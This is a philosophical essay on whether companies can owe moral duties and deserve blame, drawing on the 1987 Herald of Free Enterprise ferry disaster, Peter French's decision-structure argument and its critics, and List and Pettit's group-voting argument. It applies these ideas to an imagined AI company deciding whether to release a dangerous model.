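# Whether corporations can bear moral duties not to endanger the public

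## What it means to say that a company owes the public a duty

The debate over corporate moral responsibility is about whether a company can owe moral duties and deserve blame in its own right, apart from the people who own it, run it and work for it. The law has long treated companies as persons of a kind, able to own property, sign contracts and pay fines. Philosophers disagree about whether companies should also count as persons morally, and several have tested their answers against the loss of a British car ferry.

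On the night of 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured in and the ship capsized in two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The British government's record of the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, had been asleep in his cabin. But Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation also severely criticised the operating company, Townsend Car Ferries, where no single person was in charge of safety. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) repeats the investigation's verdict that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness".

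An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged seven individuals and the company, by then renamed P & O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The charges alleged an "obvious" risk that the ship would sail with its doors open, but the judge, Sir Michael Turner, did not find the risk obvious: "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them." He directed the jury to acquit the five most senior defendants, and the prosecution dropped its case against the chief officer and the assistant bosun. The case against the company failed for a connected reason, according to *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales. Under English law, a company could be convicted of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as the company was also guilty,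 and the prosecution had too little evidence against any such person.

An acquittal is weak evidence of moral innocence, since a criminal court decides a narrower question than whether someone acted wrongly, and requires more proof than a moral judgment does. The seven may have deserved more blame than they got. But the same pattern appeared in other disasters. The Law Commission grouped the ferry case with the King's Cross underground fire (31 dead), the Piper Alpha oil platform (167) and the Clapham rail crash (35). In each case an inquiry criticised the organisation, but nobody was convicted of manslaughter. The inspector at Clapham wrote that the errors went "much wider and higher in the organisation" than the people working that day.

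### Cause, accountability, duty and blame

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who brought the *Herald* into this debate in 2007, distinguishes several meanings of "responsible". Something can be the *cause* of a harm without being open to blame, like the seawater that capsized the ship. Someone is *accountable* for a harm if they have to answer for it and put it right, whoever did it, as a parent does when a child breaks a window. To be *responsible* in the full sense is to be a proper target of blame for something bad, or of credit for something good. Few people would deny that the ferry company's way of working helped to cause the deaths, or that the company had to answer for them. Philosophers disagree over whether anyone could properly blame the company itself.

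Blaming also has two parts. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) distinguish believing that an agent is blameworthy from holding it responsible, which adds a hostile response such as resentment, shunning, a fine or prison. One could think a company blameworthy and still see good reasons not to punish it.

A duty is a demand on conduct that applies even while everything is going well. To *breach* a duty is to fail to do what it demands. To *deserve blame* for the breach, one must also lack a good excuse. A shipping line that relied on a reputable surveyor who lied to it may have sent out an unsafe ship without deserving blame. *Liability to pay* can be separate from duty, breach and blame, since an insurer pays for a wreck without having wronged anyone, while a bankrupt wrongdoer may pay nothing.

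The defence of the *Herald*'s captain shows why it matters which duty is in question. His lawyer said that he had relied on procedures for closing the doors that had proved safe on 60,000 Channel crossings. If the duty is only not to drown passengers, the company kept it on all those crossings and broke it once. Endangerment is different: it means exposing people to a risk of serious harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Under a duty not to endanger, every sailing on which the doors could have stayed open unnoticed was a candidate for breach, and the safe arrivals were partly luck. (How much risk it takes to wrong someone is a question for the ethics of risk, and a hard one.)

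Most of the philosophical literature is about who deserves blame for a harm that has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) contrasts this with "forward looking" responsibility, which concerns what a group should do to remedy a harm and stop it happening again, and notes that this kind provokes less dispute about what groups are. However, someone can agree that a ferry company had to compensate the bereaved and mend its procedures after an accident without agreeing that it had owed the passengers anything before the ferry sailed. A duty not to endanger the public applies before any harm occurs, and if a company can breach it inexcusably, we still have to ask whether the company deserves blame.

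### Which groups are in question

The word "group" covers very different things, and arguments that work for one kind of group fail for another. List imagines pedestrians in a town centre who converge in a way no one could have foreseen, causing a stampede in which people get hurt. These pedestrians are a *crowd*. They have no common plan and no way of making one, so if none of them did wrong, there is nothing else to blame.

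People *acting jointly* share a plan, as when two friends carry a wardrobe downstairs. If they drop it on a neighbour, both may be at fault as individuals, and we need not suppose that the pair is a third agent with intentions of its own.

A *corporate agent* is an organised group that forms its own beliefs and goals through a procedure and acts on them. List counts anything as an agent if it has representations of how the world is, goals for how it should be, and the capacity to act on the world in line with both. He thinks firms, courts, universities and states meet this test. He allows that a thermostat can meet it too, so a company could be an agent in this sense and still be no more blameworthy than a thermostat, because moral responsibility requires further capacities.

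Whether a group is a crowd or an organisation affects what one can infer about its members from the group's responsibility. Virginia Held made this point in 1970, in a passage that List quotes. If a random collection consists only of M, N and Q, and the collection is morally responsible, then it seems to follow that M, N and Q are each responsible. An organised group is more than M, N and Q, because a full description of it must include how they make decisions. Nothing about M follows directly from that group's responsibility. The inference also fails in the other direction, since a bosun's negligence does not by itself make the company negligent.

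### Individualism and collectivism

*Individualism* about responsibility is the view that only human beings, never organisations, can owe moral duties or deserve blame. Part of its appeal is moral. In 1948, H. D. Lewis held that nobody is guilty except for conduct he himself considered wrong, and he called collective responsibility "barbarous". Later individualists are milder, but they share his worry that blaming a group means blaming people who did nothing.

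Velasquez (1983) makes the classic modern case against corporate moral responsibility in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*. He argues that responsibility for an act belongs to the agent in whom the act originates. An act originates in me if I formed the intention to do it and then carried it out by moving a body that I directly control. A company has no mind to form intentions and no body to move, so what people call its acts originate in the human beings who planned and performed them, and those people bear the responsibility. He also argues from fairness. Calling something morally responsible means that it is liable to blame and punishment, and nobody can punish a company without punishing its members, some of whom may be innocent.

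This argument is powerful when a board has planned a fraud. It applies less directly to the *Herald*, because nobody intended the ship to sail with its doors open, and Velasquez expressly sets aside negligence and omissions when he states his principle. Most endangerment is of this kind, as when nobody makes a check or a warning reaches the wrong person. An individualist can extend the principle by tracing each omission to a person who could and should have acted. This will work for many disasters, but it is doubtful where every such person had a reasonable excuse.

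Individualists can still favour heavy fines on companies as a way to compensate victims and deter other boards, while treating talk of corporate guilt as a figure of speech. They can also insist that the public has a right not to be endangered by ferries, but they hold that the corresponding duty falls on directors, managers and crew.

*Collectivism* is the view that some organisations can owe duties and deserve blame in their own right, in addition to their members. A collectivist can therefore blame the bosun for sleeping, the directors for putting nobody in charge of safety, and the company for the way it ran its ships. The view is controversial because, in the limiting case, an organisation might be responsible for an outcome for which none of its members bears any responsibility. List accepts this implication. Defenders start from the ordinary practice of resenting companies and nations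 as well as individuals. David Cooper argued in 1968 that statements blaming a collective do not translate into statements about particular members, because the collective can continue to exist when its members change. Cooper conceded that the practice might be mistaken, so it cannot settle whether collectivism is true.

Hasnas (2017) takes a position between the two in *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*. He assumes for the sake of argument that companies can bear moral responsibility, but argues that we should not attribute it to them. He thinks that we can achieve every useful purpose of doing so by other means, and that the practice is incompatible with the basic values of a liberal society. His argument is about what we gain by blaming companies, so one could accept it and still think that the ferry company had failed in a duty.

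### The argument from shortfall

Philosophers first used the *Herald* disaster to illustrate an argument for collectivism. Let R be the amount of blame that a harm seems to call for, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the amounts that the individuals involved deserve. The responsibility shortfall is R − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ). Pettit thinks that shortfalls are always likely in organisations, because individuals will often be "blamelessly ignorant" of how their contributions combine. If only human beings can deserve blame, nobody deserves the remainder, and the 193 deaths begin to look like a natural misfortune. Collectivists can instead assign the remainder to the company itself. Pettit also worries about incentives, since people could set up organisations in order to do harm through them while each keeps an excuse.

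List, although he is a collectivist and Pettit's co-author, says that the conclusion does not follow. Even if individualism leaves undesirable shortfalls in responsibility, that does not show that something exists to fill them. It may be an unfortunate fact that some harms exceed the blame anyone deserves for them, and wishful thinking to expect a guilty company behind every one. In a stampede, for example, people get hurt although nobody is at fault, and it would be silly to invent a culpable crowd. If no individual did wrong in the *Herald* case, individualists can likewise say that nobody was to blame, including the company.

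Bhargava and Velasquez go further and reject the calculation itself. They argue that a bad event does not generate a particular amount of responsibility that must be assigned to someone. On their view, R has no value until one has found an agent who did wrong, so there is nothing to subtract from and the notion of a shortfall is confused. They answer the worry about incentives by pointing out that people who build an organisation to shield their own wrongdoing are blameworthy for building it. That seems right about such people, but it does not help with the ferry, where nobody had made the company sloppy in order to escape blame.

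The objection to the arithmetic seems correct to me, and collectivists would do better to drop the arithmetic. But the objection doesn't settle the case of the *Herald*, which differs from the stampede in a way that has nothing to do with quantities. No one in the town centre had failed to do anything they ought to have done, whereas the ferry company carried passengers for a living and had put no one in charge of their safety. Individualists will reply that particular directors ought to have appointed someone, and where that is true, the failing is theirs. Collectivists will say that the failing was in how the organisation made decisions, and that it might persist through any number of individually reasonable directors. List reports Hein Duijf's suggestion that an apparent shortfall in responsibility is a sign that our theory of responsibility needs revising, but that we could revise it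 by denying the shortfall, by judging individuals more strictly, or by admitting organisations as responsible agents. To choose the last option, we need independent grounds for thinking that a company can be a proper target of blame.

### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question is pressing for them because their own leaders describe the danger. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, than surrender humanity's control over its future. The same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed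 limit" on AI development. He said that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment (roughly, how reliably it does what its makers intend), as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The judge in the ferry trial could find no one to whom the risk had been obvious beforehand, whereas these executives have described the risk in advance, though giving a general warning is some way short of knowing that a particular model is unsafe.

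Altman, Brockman and OpenAI itself all signed OpenAI's statement. The company can bind itself morally only if it is an agent and can understand moral reasons. Peter French argued that companies are agents because of their decision structure, while List and Pettit based their case on the way groups vote. But a company might pursue goals without understanding moral reasons, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If a company fails either condition, the individualists are right, and the remaining question is which human beings owe the duty. If it meets both, the questions are what it owes to the people its products put at risk, when a failure is its fault, and what follows for its engineers, directors and shareholders. Another is whether the duty lasts after those people have left and the company has changed its name, as Townsend Car Ferries did.

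## French's argument from the company's decision structure

In the 1970s the *New York Times* columnist Tom Wicker attacked the Gulf Oil Corporation over an advertisement that spread the blame for the energy crisis across all of society. Wicker thought Gulf deserved most of it. The American philosopher Peter French opened his 1979 paper "The Corporation as a Moral Person" with this column. He asked what such an accusation can mean when its target is a company, leaving aside whether Wicker was right. He answered that it can mean just what it means when the target is a human being.

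### One event under two descriptions

French distinguishes the causal sense of "responsible", which he calls "who-dun-it", from moral accountability, a "liability to answer" that he thinks requires more than causing an event. The subject must have intended the act, or the event must have resulted directly from something the subject did intentionally. The second alternative matters for endangerment. Nobody at Townsend Car Ferries intended the *Herald* to sail with its doors open, but if the company could intend anything, it intended the ship to sail.

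French takes his account of intentional action from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an act is intentional only under a description. When Hamlet stabs through the curtain in his mother's room, he intentionally kills the person hiding behind it. That person is Polonius, but Hamlet does not know this, so by the same act he kills Polonius unintentionally. On Davidson's view, someone is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one true description.

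French then argues that a single event can have one description under which an executive acted intentionally and another under which a company did. He says that a company's chart of roles, together with the rules that make a decision count as the company's, entitles us to move from the executive's description to the company's. He calls the chart and rules together the *corporate internal decision structure*, and later called this structure a "redescription license" (quoted in Pfeiffer, *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, 1990).

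The chart shows who holds which post, who reports to whom, and at what level people settle each kind of question. The rules, which French calls recognition rules, let people inside the company tell whether a decision is the company's. University lecture notes on French's paper, *Corporate Moral Agency*, compare the structure to chess. The chart is like the set of pieces, the rules are like the ways the pieces may move, and a game is more than the movements of any one piece. Under French's rules, the right people must have made the decision by the right procedure, and it must also fit the company's general policy. French cites an executive who called this policy the company's "basic belief", and distinguishes it from the image the company presents to the public.

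French says that when an act meets both tests, we can properly describe it as done for the company's reasons, and so as something the company did intentionally. He concluded in 1979 that companies are "full-fledged moral persons". That conclusion needs the further premise that anything that can act intentionally is thereby a moral person, which Axeman (1990) attributes to French in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*. This premise is by far the most doubtful in the argument.

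### Gulf Oil and the uranium cartel

French imagines three Gulf executives, X, Y and Z, who must decide whether Gulf will join a world uranium cartel. They have a large stack of factual reports, contingency plans, financial estimates and legal opinions, which junior staff have prepared and various departments have revised. Some of the staff may have had private reasons for slanting their reports, but revision has diluted the influence of those reasons by the time the papers reach the executives. X, Y and Z vote to join. Gulf's rules authorise them to settle the matter by a vote, so we can redescribe their voting as Gulf's deciding to join the cartel.

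Now suppose that X voted yes because someone bribed him. X has done something wrong and must answer for it. But X has not joined a uranium cartel, and could not, because only a company in the uranium business can. Gulf joined, and whether it acted wrongly may have nothing to do with the bribe. French admits that Gulf cannot join unless somebody in X's post votes in favour, but he thinks this shows only that a company acts through people, not that the company's reasons are theirs.

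The example is persuasive in showing that Gulf joined, but less clear about Gulf's reasons. If all three executives had taken bribes and ignored Gulf's interests, the vote would still be valid, but it would be odd to say that Gulf joined to secure its long-term supply of uranium. French can reply that the reports and the policy supplied that reason, even if the executives did not share it. This seems right if the reports shaped the outcome. If they did not, French has shown only that the vote binds the company.

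### An AI company releases a model

The same tests apply to a frontier AI company's most important decision, whether to release a model. Suppose a company called Tarn has trained a new model, and its testers report that the model gives amateurs useful help in making a dangerous virus. Tarn's organization chart assigns release decisions to a committee of the chief executive, the head of research and the head of safety. Its rules require the committee to read the testers' report before voting, and require the board to ratify the release of any model with dangerous abilities.

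The committee reads the report and votes two to one to release the model. The board ratifies the decision. The reason recorded in the minutes is that a rival will launch within the month. On French's account, Tarn has released the model and has its own reason for doing so. This is true even if the chief executive was thinking of his bonus and the head of research wanted to embarrass a former colleague, and even though the head of safety voted against release.

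Suppose instead that the chief executive expects to lose the vote, so he telephones an engineer the night before and tells him to switch the model on. The chart does not give him authority over the release, and no rule recognises his decision as Tarn's, so the release is his act, not the company's. If the committee later learns what he did and votes to leave the model running because customers have begun to pay, keeping it available is Tarn's decision from that point on.

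Habits can also change the decision structure. Suppose the chief executive released the last six models by telephone, the committee approved each one afterwards, and the staff now treat his call as final. The seventh call is then probably Tarn's decision, regardless of the written rules.

A decision can also follow a company's procedure but violate its policy. Tarn may have published a *safety framework*, meaning a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. The committee and the board may then go through every required step and release a model that the framework forbids them to release. If a decision has to fit published policy in order to be the company's, then Tarn did not release the model, and any company could disown its worst decisions by publishing a policy against them beforehand. Defenders of French should identify a company's policy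 by what it regularly funds, rewards and approves, which would make Tarn's policy to launch first.

Tarn intentionally released the model, and the release directly endangered the public. This is enough to meet French's condition on accountability, even if Tarn did not intend to put anyone in danger.

### From moral persons to moral actors

Even philosophers who agreed that companies could be responsible thought that French had claimed too much. Thomas Donaldson asked in 1982 whether companies should have the vote if they are moral persons with all the usual rights, and what it would mean for one to worship as it pleased. He also pointed out that a cat about to attack a mouse and a computer alphabetizing a list of names both act intentionally, though nobody considers either a moral person.

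French gave up the claim that companies are moral persons, and in his 1995 textbook *Corporate Ethics* he held only that they are moral "actors". To be one, a company must have purposes, plans and interests that motivate some of its behaviour. It must be able to make rational decisions and to consider arguments about its intentions. It must also be able to respond to events and to ethical criticism by changing intentions and habits that harm others. This last condition recalls his principle of responsive adjustment, under which failing to change one's ways after causing harm can itself attract blame. A company might have these abilities to a greater or lesser extent, and French thought that its decision structure provided all of them.

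French also changed his account of intention. In 1979 he had written of "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief", which raises the question of how a company can have desires. By 1996 he held that to intend something is to plan to do it, and that desires and beliefs are at most marginal to this. Tarn's plan to release its model exists in budgets, schedules and instructions, so people can identify it without showing that the company feels a desire.

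After the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that companies may spend freely on political speech, some philosophers and lawyers told French that his theory had laid the groundwork for the ruling. French answered that the ruling did not reflect his view. Justice Antonin Scalia had defended corporate speech as the speech of the many individuals who associate in a company, whereas French holds that what a company says need not express the beliefs of anyone in it.

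### Decisions that bypass the chart

John Danley replied to French in a 1980 paper, "Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry". According to lecture notes on the paper, also titled *Corporate Moral Agency*, Danley objected that the decision structure does not reflect how people in companies make decisions. If it were redrawn to do so, it could no longer be used to tell the company's acts from unauthorised ones. *Seeing the elephant*, which draws on organisation theory, likewise contrasts lawyers' and philosophers' models with how people in companies behave.

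French's defenders can answer that the real structure includes unwritten practices as well as written rules. *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann 2006) discusses both formal and informal decisions under the structure. French also borrowed the idea of a recognition rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that a legal system's basic rule exists in the practice of its officials, whether or not anyone has written it down. A practice of this kind is still a standard, which a mere regularity is not. If Tarn's staff often take laptops home and keep them, nobody at Tarn treats that regularity as settling what Tarn will do, but they do treat the chief executive's decision that way. The reply works, but it means that documents alone can't show the whole structure, so organisational charts of the kind that Florida has subpoenaed from OpenAI would reveal only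 part of it.

Danley also argued that a company could never act illegally if its structure, including its charter, defined which acts were its own. A charter does not authorise crimes, so any crime would fall outside the structure and belong to the individuals alone. The answer, as with Tarn's safety framework, is that a company whose managers reward fraud year after year has a policy of fraud.

Danley's remaining complaint is harder to answer. He accused French of using "intend" so broadly that it would also apply to plants, animals and a chess computer. Danley preferred to see a company as a machine that a few people control for their own benefit, and he wanted us to focus on its designers and operators. The comparison is open to doubt, because a crane's operators stand outside it, while a company's executives hold posts that its rules define and can lose them under the same rules. But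 French's later theory implies that Danley was partly right. If planning is enough for intention, a chess computer may well intend to take a bishop, and intention alone cannot make anything a proper target of blame.

### Crowds and companies

French's 1984 book, *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*, bases the argument on a distinction between *aggregates*, such as mobs, and *conglomerates*, such as companies and armies. An aggregate becomes a different group whenever its membership changes, while a conglomerate can outlast its members. French adds that every conglomerate has three things that aggregates lack: a decision procedure, stricter standards of conduct than apply outside it, and roles that give some members power over others.

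Pfeiffer thinks that real groups do not divide in this way. One of French's aggregates is the group of neighbours who reportedly watched a man murder Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and did nothing. Both men accepted this newspaper account, though later reporting corrected much of it. Pfeiffer suggests that even these neighbours may have had a rudimentary way of deciding. The woman on the second floor might have seen that the man on the third was calm and stayed calm herself. If a respected neighbour had shouted, all of them might have run to help. A company has more structure than this, but Pfeiffer sees the difference as one of degree.

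Pfeiffer then attacks the distinction from the company's side. Gulf's retirees say that it isn't the same company. They have a motive to insist on this if a court has convicted Gulf of something disgraceful, but if they are proud of Gulf's record, they will say that it is the same company. Pfeiffer concludes that whether a group survives a change of members depends partly on the purposes of the people asking, so the test of membership cannot sort real groups into two kinds.

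The simplest reply is to drop the membership test and look directly at the decision structure. Pfeiffer leaves room for this by allowing that French's three characteristics might serve as criteria of moral personhood, provided we accept that personhood comes in degrees. French's 1995 conditions already come in degrees, and Tarn's release committee differs greatly in degree from a glance up a stairwell.

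If agency comes in degrees, however, disorder may make a company less of an agent. Pfeiffer says that a company in a state of anarchy, where demoralised staff ignore the rules, may have no decision structure left. The *Herald*'s owners were sloppy from top to bottom, and on this view the worst-run shipping line could turn out to be the least blameworthy. French's defenders can say that such a company should answer for letting its procedures decay, as a driver answers for having got drunk, but this works only if the company once had procedures good enough to prevent the decay.

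### Whose body, and whose mind

Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act originates only in someone who forms an intention and carries it out with their own body. This challenges French's central step, because redescribing a vote as Gulf's decision does not give Gulf a body. Axeman adds that French was not entitled to rely on Davidson's theory, since nothing in Davidson's work suggests that an intentional agent could be anything but a human being.

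A defender of French could reply that Davidson's examples are human but his criterion does not mention humanity. The defender could add that the demand for a body does not settle whether Gulf acted, because Gulf's joining the cartel did involve bodily movements, those of the people who raised their hands and signed. The dispute is over whether these movements can also belong to Gulf. Velasquez assumes in his principle that they cannot, while French assumes in his redescription that they can, so neither man's starting point will persuade the other.

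Velasquez made a stronger case in 2003. He argued that people say a company "wants" to expand only by analogy with human wants, and that no amount of procedure can turn a metaphorical intention into a real one. A real intention is one its owner can be conscious of, he argued, and a company has no single consciousness. In 2006 Denis Arnold defended French using the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared intention. On Bratman's account, several people share an intention when each intends that they act together, their individual plans fit with one another, and all of them know this. Such intentions are not metaphorical, and Arnold thinks that the decision structure combines them into the company's intention.

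David Rönnegard replied that on Bratman's account a company has an intention only if every member shares it, which never happens in a large firm. He also thinks French misunderstands how companies act. When an agent signs a contract for a client, the signature counts as the client's, but the client acts only *vicariously*, through the agent. On Rönnegard's reading, French treats the company as the client and the employees as its delegates, directed by the decision structure. But the employees choose for themselves whether to follow its directions. He says that even an unethical policy cannot be responsible for anything.

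Defenders of French should reject the comparison to a client and delegate. A client exists and has wishes before hiring anyone, whereas Gulf has no decision about uranium until X, Y and Z vote. Their vote is Gulf's decision, just as raising a hand at an auction is a bid, so nothing has to pass from them to Gulf. This answers the charge that Gulf acts only by proxy, but it does not remove Rönnegard's doubt about freedom. He insists that a moral agent must be able to choose its own ends, including murder, while French takes a company's legitimate ends as given. Donaldson had already suggested that a company can use its decision procedure to change that procedure, rewriting its policies and rules, and some companies do. But every such change still depends on people who could have refused to make it.

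### The Volkswagen fraud

In 2023 a sceptic granted in *Law and Philosophy* that groups can have intentions, but argued that a large company is still the wrong group to blame. The main case is Volkswagen, where engineers directed by managers built "defeat devices", which detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and made it look cleaner than it was. If the agent that committed this fraud was made up of Volkswagen's managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them. If it was made up of everybody who worked there, it included people who fitted windscreens and served lunch, who knew nothing of the scheme and had no say in it.

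The article compares workers such as the windscreen fitter with the crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates agree to turn south, and one of them turns the wheel while the enslaved crew scrub the deck. It would be absurd to say that everyone on board turned the ship. French needs something that connects the fitter to the managers' decision, and the article argues that a decision structure cannot do this. Anyone can draw up a chart that gives posts to strangers and authorises crimes, but the strangers do not become guilty when the chart's author commits one. Employment does not provide the connection either. If Volkswagen dismisses its tree surgeon and then hires his new firm to trim the same trees, it seems arbitrary to say that the trimming is no longer Volkswagen's act.

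French can answer the smaller examples. He spoke of a *functioning* structure, and a chart that nobody follows does not function. Volkswagen decides to have the trees trimmed in both cases, and it matters little whose act the trimming is.

The dilemma about managers and workers depends on the assumption that a group agent must consist of some list of people, which French denied from the start. In his 1984 book he held that what is true of a conglomerate need not be true of anyone in it, so blaming Volkswagen does not mean blaming the windscreen fitter. Volkswagen is not simply its management either, since managers leave and the company goes on selling the cars. Tarn's chief executive was also part of management when he telephoned the engineer, but his call was not Tarn's decision.

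The pirates are a more awkward case, because their ship does have a functioning, if brutal, structure. French's defenders probably have to accept that the ship's organisation turned south although most of those on board had no part in it. People already speak this way when they say that a dictatorship invaded its neighbour, without implying that the conscripts agreed. But this means that an organisation can be an agent in French's sense even if its members only follow its rules, whether out of loyalty, for wages or from fear.

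### Intention without moral understanding

If intending is a matter of planning, French's argument gives good reason to think that companies sometimes intend what they do, and that their reasons can differ from those of the people who voted. Anyone who agrees with Velasquez that an intention must be able to appear in a conscious mind will reject this conclusion. Those who accept it still have to answer Donaldson's objection that intending is not enough for moral agency, since a cat can plan its attack but cannot do wrong.

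French's 1995 conditions try to exclude the cat, which cannot change its plans in response to ethical criticism, but they may not exclude enough. Suppose Tarn withdraws its model after a public outcry. Tarn has then changed a harmful plan in response to ethical criticism, as French requires. The minutes might record that strangers could have died, or only that customers were leaving, and under the decision structure either would count as Tarn's reason.

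## The argument from group voting: List and Pettit

French argued that a company's rules turn its executives' votes into the company's own decisions. A sceptic can accept this and still say that the opinions behind the votes belong to the executives. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set out their theory in the 2011 book *Group Agency*, point out in reply that under some ordinary voting procedures, a group whose members each hold consistent views can adopt a conclusion that every one of them rejects. They think such a conclusion must be the group's own.

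### What makes something an agent

List and Pettit define agency functionally. Anything that pursues goals in the light of its beliefs is an agent, whatever it is made of, and even a thermostat can qualify. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to stand objects upright on a table. It registers that a bottle is lying on its side and adjusts its grip to the bottle's size and position. Pettit denies that a sunflower is an agent, though it turns reliably towards the sun, because it cannot reach its goal by different means in different circumstances.

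The same test separates a company from people who merely act together. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. Nothing about this group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. A company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations.

An agent must also be tolerably rational. It must generally act on its beliefs, form beliefs that fit the evidence, and keep its beliefs consistent with one another. The argument from voting is about consistency.

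Anthony Quinton, a British philosopher, called talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical" in a 1975 passage that List quotes. He wrote that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. List replies that Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no way of making decisions, but that an organised company is different. If Quinton were right about companies too, a company's opinion would be a summary of its members' opinions.

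### A release that nobody wants

Suppose Tarn, the invented AI company, changes how its release committee votes. Instead of voting directly on release, members A, B and C vote on three conditions, and Tarn releases a model if and only if a majority accepts each one. The conditions are that the model's dangerous capabilities are below the company's limit (P), that the safeguards against misuse hold (Q), and that the model is secure against theft (R). Each member thinks that exactly one condition fails.

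| | P: capabilities below limit | Q: safeguards hold | R: model secure | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tarn's new rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. A majority accepts each of the three conditions, and everyone agrees that the three together are enough for release, yet everyone opposes release. Pettit calls this a *discursive dilemma*, in which members who each judge consistently produce inconsistent group judgments when they vote by majority on connected questions. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found the pattern in courts, where most judges may find that a contract existed and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not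 liable.

Tarn's new rule is a *premise-based procedure*, in which the group votes on the reasons for a decision and lets the decision follow from those votes. Here the group releases a model that all three members would hold back. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) describe a hiring committee with the same pattern of votes. The committee invites a candidate to interview although no member thinks she meets all the criteria.

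Other procedures would give Tarn a different view. If the committee voted directly on release, it would reject release by three votes to none, but it would then have to reject at least one condition, and the vote would not settle which. A *distance-based* procedure picks the consistent set of answers that is closest to the members' own. Getting all three members to support release would take six changes of answer, two for each member, while getting B and C to adopt A's answers would take only four. Adopting B's or C's answers would also take four changes, so there is a three-way tie, but Tarn would withhold the model however it broke the tie.

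### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only culprit. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that when questions are connected in ways like these, no rule for combining opinions can meet four conditions together:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any opinions the members might hold, provided that each member is consistent and answers every question.
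- *Collective rationality*: the group is consistent and answers every question.
- *Anonymity*: every member's opinions have equal weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose release requires only P and Q, without R. A accepts both and favours release, B accepts only P, and C accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "hold the model back" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can count, so the committee must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself by holding that both conditions are met but the model should be held back. If it rejects them, it contradicts itself by holding that both conditions fail but the model should be released.

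A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the four conditions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) showed that the problem disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Tarn's committee cannot be lined up this way, because whoever stands in the middle is alone in rejecting one of the conditions. List and Pettit do not expect even a panel of experts to line up reliably after discussion.

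List and Pettit also decline to give some members more weight than others, partly because the group would lose information scattered among its members. The group could instead require a very large majority for every view. With k propositions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. Tarn has four propositions, counting release itself, so it would need more than three quarters, which in a committee of three means everybody. List and Pettit object that a group with such a rule would too often have no view at all. That objection seems hasty for a safety committee. If Tarn released a model only when all three members accepted every condition, they would often fail to agree, but the model would then not be released, as every member in the table wants.

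List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, as in a premise-based procedure. Under that procedure, Tarn's answer about release depends on its members' answers to other questions.

Franz Dietrich and List proved a variant about honesty in 2007, which Moen (2023) reports in *Groups as fictional agents* as follows. Suppose a rule for connected questions works for all opinions and always gives consistent and complete answers. Suppose also that a shift of votes in one direction can never move the group in the other, and that no member can gain by misstating an opinion. Then one member is a dictator. So if Tarn wants a workable procedure without a dictator, it has to accept one that members can manipulate.

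### From a voting result to an agent

In outline, List and Pettit argue that a group that acts on inconsistent views will defeat its own purposes, so it needs a way of keeping them consistent. Given the theorem, it cannot do so by copying its members' opinions question by question, and must sometimes adopt a view that few or none of them hold. Two groups with the same mix of opinions among their members can even reach opposite conclusions because they use different procedures. List and Pettit infer that such a group forms its own views with a "surprising degree of autonomy", and that we cannot explain what it does unless we treat it as an agent.

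This refutes Quinton's view as he stated it, since Tarn's "yes" to release does not summarise what its members think about release. But the "yes" still depends entirely on their opinions about P, Q and R, and anyone who knew those nine votes and the rule could work it out. A spreadsheet that combines examiners' marks can likewise pass a student whom every examiner would have failed, and nobody concludes that the spreadsheet has a view of its own. A sceptic can therefore replace Quinton's summary with a more complicated formula and still deny that the company is an agent.

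List and Pettit's best answer is to return to the functional definition. A spreadsheet does nothing with its result, whereas Tarn rents servers, reassures customers and plans its next model on the assumption that this one is safe, and may change course if the assumption proves false. On this reading, the voting result shows that if Tarn behaves like an agent, its beliefs need not be those of its members, but it does not prove that Tarn is an agent.

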